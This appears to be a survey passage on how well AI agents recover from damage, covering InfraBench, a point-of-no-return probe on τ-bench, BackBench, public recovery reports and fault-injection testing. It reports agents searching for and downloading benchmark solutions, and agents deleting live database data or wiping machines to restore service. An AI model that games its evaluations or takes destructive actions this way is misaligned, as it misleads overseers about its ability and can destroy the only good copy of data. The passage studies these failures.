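*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 infrastructure repairs, with three attempts at each. The agents had full administrator rights. AIOpsLab and ITBench, the benchmarks used for STRATUS, mainly test whether a service works again. Where the task allows, InfraBench also tests whether the repair survives a restart and whether the agent cleaned up afterwards.

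In one task, the agent has to recover data from SQLite, a database program built into many applications. SQLite can write recent changes to a separate file, the write-ahead log, then later copy them into the main database file and discard the log. The repair depends on pages in the log, and merely opening the database can trigger this copying and remove them. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations at least once opened the database before saving the log.

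Opening the database to see what is wrong with it can make the system unrecoverable here, although most people would consider this a natural and harmless first step. Copying the log to another folder first would keep the repair possible. As a general rule, a harness could take a snapshot of the files before the agent runs any diagnostic program, even one that is supposed to be read-only.

The scores for this task warrant some caution because agents also searched for the grading material. A review of the command logs flagged 22 such actions across the benchmark, 19 of them in the SQLite task. One combination downloaded the published solution twice. Gao and colleagues kept these runs in the results and disclosed the problem.

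Across the benchmark, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether it would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up. The three groups of checks come from different tasks, and only two tasks had clean-up checks, so the percentages do not describe successive stages of the same repairs. The lower pass rate on whether repairs would last still matters for a backup policy, because the restored state has to last. In one network task, an agent could correct the live settings without saving them, and the fault would return at the next restart.

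Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, can rebuild one machine's copy from the others. When copies were inconsistent or the network had a fault, a few agents restored service by deleting a machine's live data or wiping the machine so that it would rejoin the cluster. This may work if the other copies are complete. If they are not, the agent has deleted the only good version of some records, and the cluster can still look healthy afterwards.

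Three attempts per task are enough to compare common mistakes but not to find rare ones. The strongest combination cost an estimated $57.82 for 36 attempts, or about $1.61 each. At that price, 3,000 attempts would cost about $4,800. They would take up to 1,500 hours of machine time with the usual half-hour limit per attempt. A large developer could easily afford this for one dangerous situation, but less easily for hundreds.

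### Cutting a run short to see if the goal is still reachable

AgentRelBench and InfraBench inspect a system after the agent has finished. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for the step at which success became impossible. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Each task comes with a list of the correct database changes. Their probe works as follows:

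1. Apply the correct changes to a fresh database and save the result as the target.
2. Replay the agent's failed run up to a chosen step and stop there.
3. Apply the correct changes that are still missing.
4. Check whether the database now matches the target.
5. Repeat this for every possible stopping point.

If the database matches for early stopping points but not for later ones, the step in between was the point of no return. Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) had one. The share was 36.4% for the airline and 2.3% for the shop. In the other 530 runs, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while the goal was still within reach.

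In a subset of 38 failed runs that had a point of no return, that point came on average 42% of the way through the run. A harness that checks only the final result would detect the problem long after the agent had lost the chance to correct it.

Naagarajan and Streif repeated the probe elsewhere and reported shares from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for a telecom help desk, but it is unclear what these two figures mean. The column is labelled "recov.", but its caption defines the share as failures in which some step made the goal unreachable. By that definition, the telecom agent made the goal unreachable in 87.4% of its failures. The coding figure does not fit the definition, because the paper also locates a decisive step in 120 of the 198 coding runs (61%). Under a looser test, which asks only whether the known repair can still be inserted into the code, 52.4% of the runs were beyond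 recovery, and a stricter test should not give a lower figure. The 7.6% may therefore count runs that were still recoverable. The 66 of 596 is much clearer, because the paper gives the same meaning and counts throughout.

As a control for the probe, replaying a complete run must give the same verdict as the benchmark's own scoring. In a newer version of the airline tasks, the two verdicts agreed in only 80 of 100 runs, so Naagarajan and Streif did not report a share for those tasks.

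The probe tests only whether applying the missing correct changes would reach the target. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight. Applying the missing change adds the right flight but leaves the wrong one in the database, so the database doesn't match the target. The probe would count the goal as unreachable even if the agent could cancel the wrong booking for free. In control theory terms, it maps the recoverable set of a single policy, and the viability kernel may be larger. The probe can also miss harm, because the database could still match the target after an agent emailed one customer's address to another.

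The method would be easy to adapt to test fallbacks. A tester could stop the run at each step, run the company's restore procedure instead of the correct changes, and check whether it restored the data in time. In the τ-bench version, the replay needs no language model, so testing every step takes little compute.

### How well agents recover from harm

BackBench scenarios begin after something has gone wrong. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) built 50 of them on a simulated Linux desktop, using each starting situation twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50. In one scenario, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company-wide chat channel. A good recovery means deleting the message, checking who still has access to the file, sharing it in the right channel and telling the people concerned.

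Li and colleagues compared three versions of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One worked without help. The other two each drafted ten recovery plans and carried out the best one. In one of these, a language model following written criteria chose the plan, and in the other, a small reward model trained on 1,130 human comparisons of plans chose it. People then watched pairs of complete recoveries and picked the better one in each pair.

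The version with the reward model scored 120 points above the plain agent on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, which corresponds to people preferring it 67% of the time. The version with written criteria scored 75 points above the plain agent and won 61% of the time. The advantage was greatest with the 15-step limit, which leaves an agent fewer steps to correct a poor plan.

These scores are relative, so they do not measure how often any version fully recovered. If one agent leaves the spreadsheet public and another removes it but forgets to tell anyone, the second wins without finishing the job. People also disagreed about what a good recovery is. When two people rated the same pair of plans, their agreement was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones, which could reward an agent for skipping the kind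 of clean-up that InfraBench checks. A benchmark could reduce this problem by first testing the final state automatically, then asking people to compare only the recoveries that passed.

BackBench also tells the agent that harm has occurred, whereas in ordinary work somebody has to notice it first.

### Public reports of recovery

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looks for evidence of real use of eight recovery methods in 26 coding tools, 12 systems for running agents over long periods and 12 research systems. It records the strongest public evidence for each method in each system, up to 9 November 2026. In 128 cases, that evidence was a report by somebody who had used the method in a real run.

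| Method | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Reading saved logs | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, sandboxes and validation checks together | 39 | 3 |
| All methods | 128 | 19 |

Of the remaining 109 reports, 54 describe a partial recovery, 45 describe a failure, and 10 are unclear. For example, a user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost uncommitted work. In Kilo Code, a user found that reverting a session removed the main agent's edits but kept those of its subagents. In both cases the undo worked as designed, but the user had expected something else.

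The 19 in 128 is not a success rate, because the only evidence from users for 98 of the reports is GitHub issues, and people rarely open one to say that a restore went well. The comparison between methods is a little more informative, because the same bias affects all of them to some degree. Logs may have done better because a person reads them and decides what to repair, whereas a checkpoint restores whatever it covered. Language models did the initial classification, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

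The study found no coding tool or long-running system that compensates for an agent's effects on outside services. Compensation had been evaluated in three of the research systems, but none of the 12 had a public report of its use in real operation. Hapuarachchi also co-wrote the paper on RAC, one of those research systems, and discloses this.

The research literature has a similar gap. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works, of which 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any rollback of decisions based on it. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required. The survey does not cover the whole field, but many of its searches targeted rollback and related topics, so a failure to look is unlikely to explain the small number.

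### Fault injection with a stated result

A team can use fault injection to learn whether its fallback works before an accident happens. Testers deliberately break part of a running system and watch how it recovers. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that testers specify the expected outcome before they cause the fault.

One of Jarmak's tests lets an agent produce a plan, some tool results and a record of its progress, then removes the process that was running it. A replacement must use only the stored records to identify the same completed steps and choose the same next step. If it also needs an open session, an untracked file or an operator's memory, the fallback depends on something the team did not know about. Jarmak had learned this from an audit, which found that all 13 workflow files behind one of Jarmak's own projects existed only on a local machine,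 with no backup.

The timing of the fault matters most when the agent affects an outside service. For the $500 transfer to Bob, a tester could write down the following expectations:

| When the process stops | What the replacement finds | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before storing the request | Nothing | Create one request and send it |
| After storing the request but before sending it | A request without a receipt | Send it with the stored reference number |
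| After the bank pays but before the receipt is stored | A request without a receipt | Send it with the same number, and the bank returns the first receipt |
| After storing the receipt | A receipt | Send nothing |

In every row, Bob should receive exactly $500, including the two middle rows, which look the same to the replacement.

Random faults would rarely hit the gap between making the payment and storing the receipt. If the task takes ten minutes and the gap lasts 50 milliseconds, a fault at a random time has a 1 in 12,000 chance of hitting it. The tester would need about 36,000 runs for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, but only one run if they stop the process at that exact point.

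Without a stated expectation, a tester may accept any result that looks healthy. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) give the example of an agent that saves an approved document as version A and then a failed edit as version B. After a fault, the software restores B because it is newer, and the agent repairs it and finishes with a valid document. The restore is exact and the task succeeds, but the rules allow work to continue only from A. Zhang and Liu reproduced this kind of hidden error in small file-editing tests. They therefore record separately whether the starting point was allowed, whether the restore was accurate and whether the task succeeded.

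They also call for both tests in which continuing is right and tests in which stopping is right, so that software that always stops would not pass. Their experiments supplied the rules in advance, so the results do not show whether an agent could judge for itself which version to trust.

Recovery can drop protections that were in place before the fault, so a test has to check those protections as well as the data.

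### What to record at every step

AgentRelBench and InfraBench could both give a good score to an agent that had no fallback for part of its work. Suppose an agent has to reorganize a table on a nearly full disk, and a tester saves a copy of the whole system after each step and later runs the restore on each copy.

| Step | Data good? | Result of the restore |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the free space | Yes | Works, losing 20 minutes of orders |
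| 2. Delete the old backup to make room | Yes | Fails |
| 3. Reorganize the table | Yes | Fails |
| 4. Make a new backup | Yes | Works, losing nothing |

At the end, the data are good, the task is complete and a fresh backup exists, but the agent did its riskiest work, the reorganization, with no way to restore the data. If that step damages the data in 1 run in 100, a test of the final state would probably need hundreds of runs to reveal the problem. Testing the restore at each step reveals it in the first run.

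A benchmark of the recoverable set would therefore need to keep a record like this for every step of every run:

- whether the current state is acceptable, judged from the whole system and not only the fields the task mentions
- which backup policy the tester ran from that state, whether it succeeded, how long it took and how much data it lost
- which copies, credentials and permissions the policy needed, and whether the agent could have changed them
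- every effect outside the snapshot, such as an email or a booking, with its compensation and the deadline for using it
- whether the agent continued, retreated or asked for help, and whether the rules allowed that choice

Testers could then report three rates alongside task completion: how often agents caused damage, how often they left the recoverable set, and how often they retreated when they needed to and still could. The second rate depends on the backup policy, so benchmarks with different restore procedures could give the same agent different scores.

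The main practical difficulty is the number of restores. At one restore per step, 3,000 runs of 50 steps would need 150,000 restores, although testers can run them in parallel after the agent has finished. A binary search would find a single point of no return in about six restores, but it assumes that a lost fallback never comes back. In the table example, the restore works at both the beginning and the end, so a binary search could miss the steps in between where it fails. Testers can reduce the number of restores more safely by skipping only the steps that changed neither the data nor anything the restore depends on.
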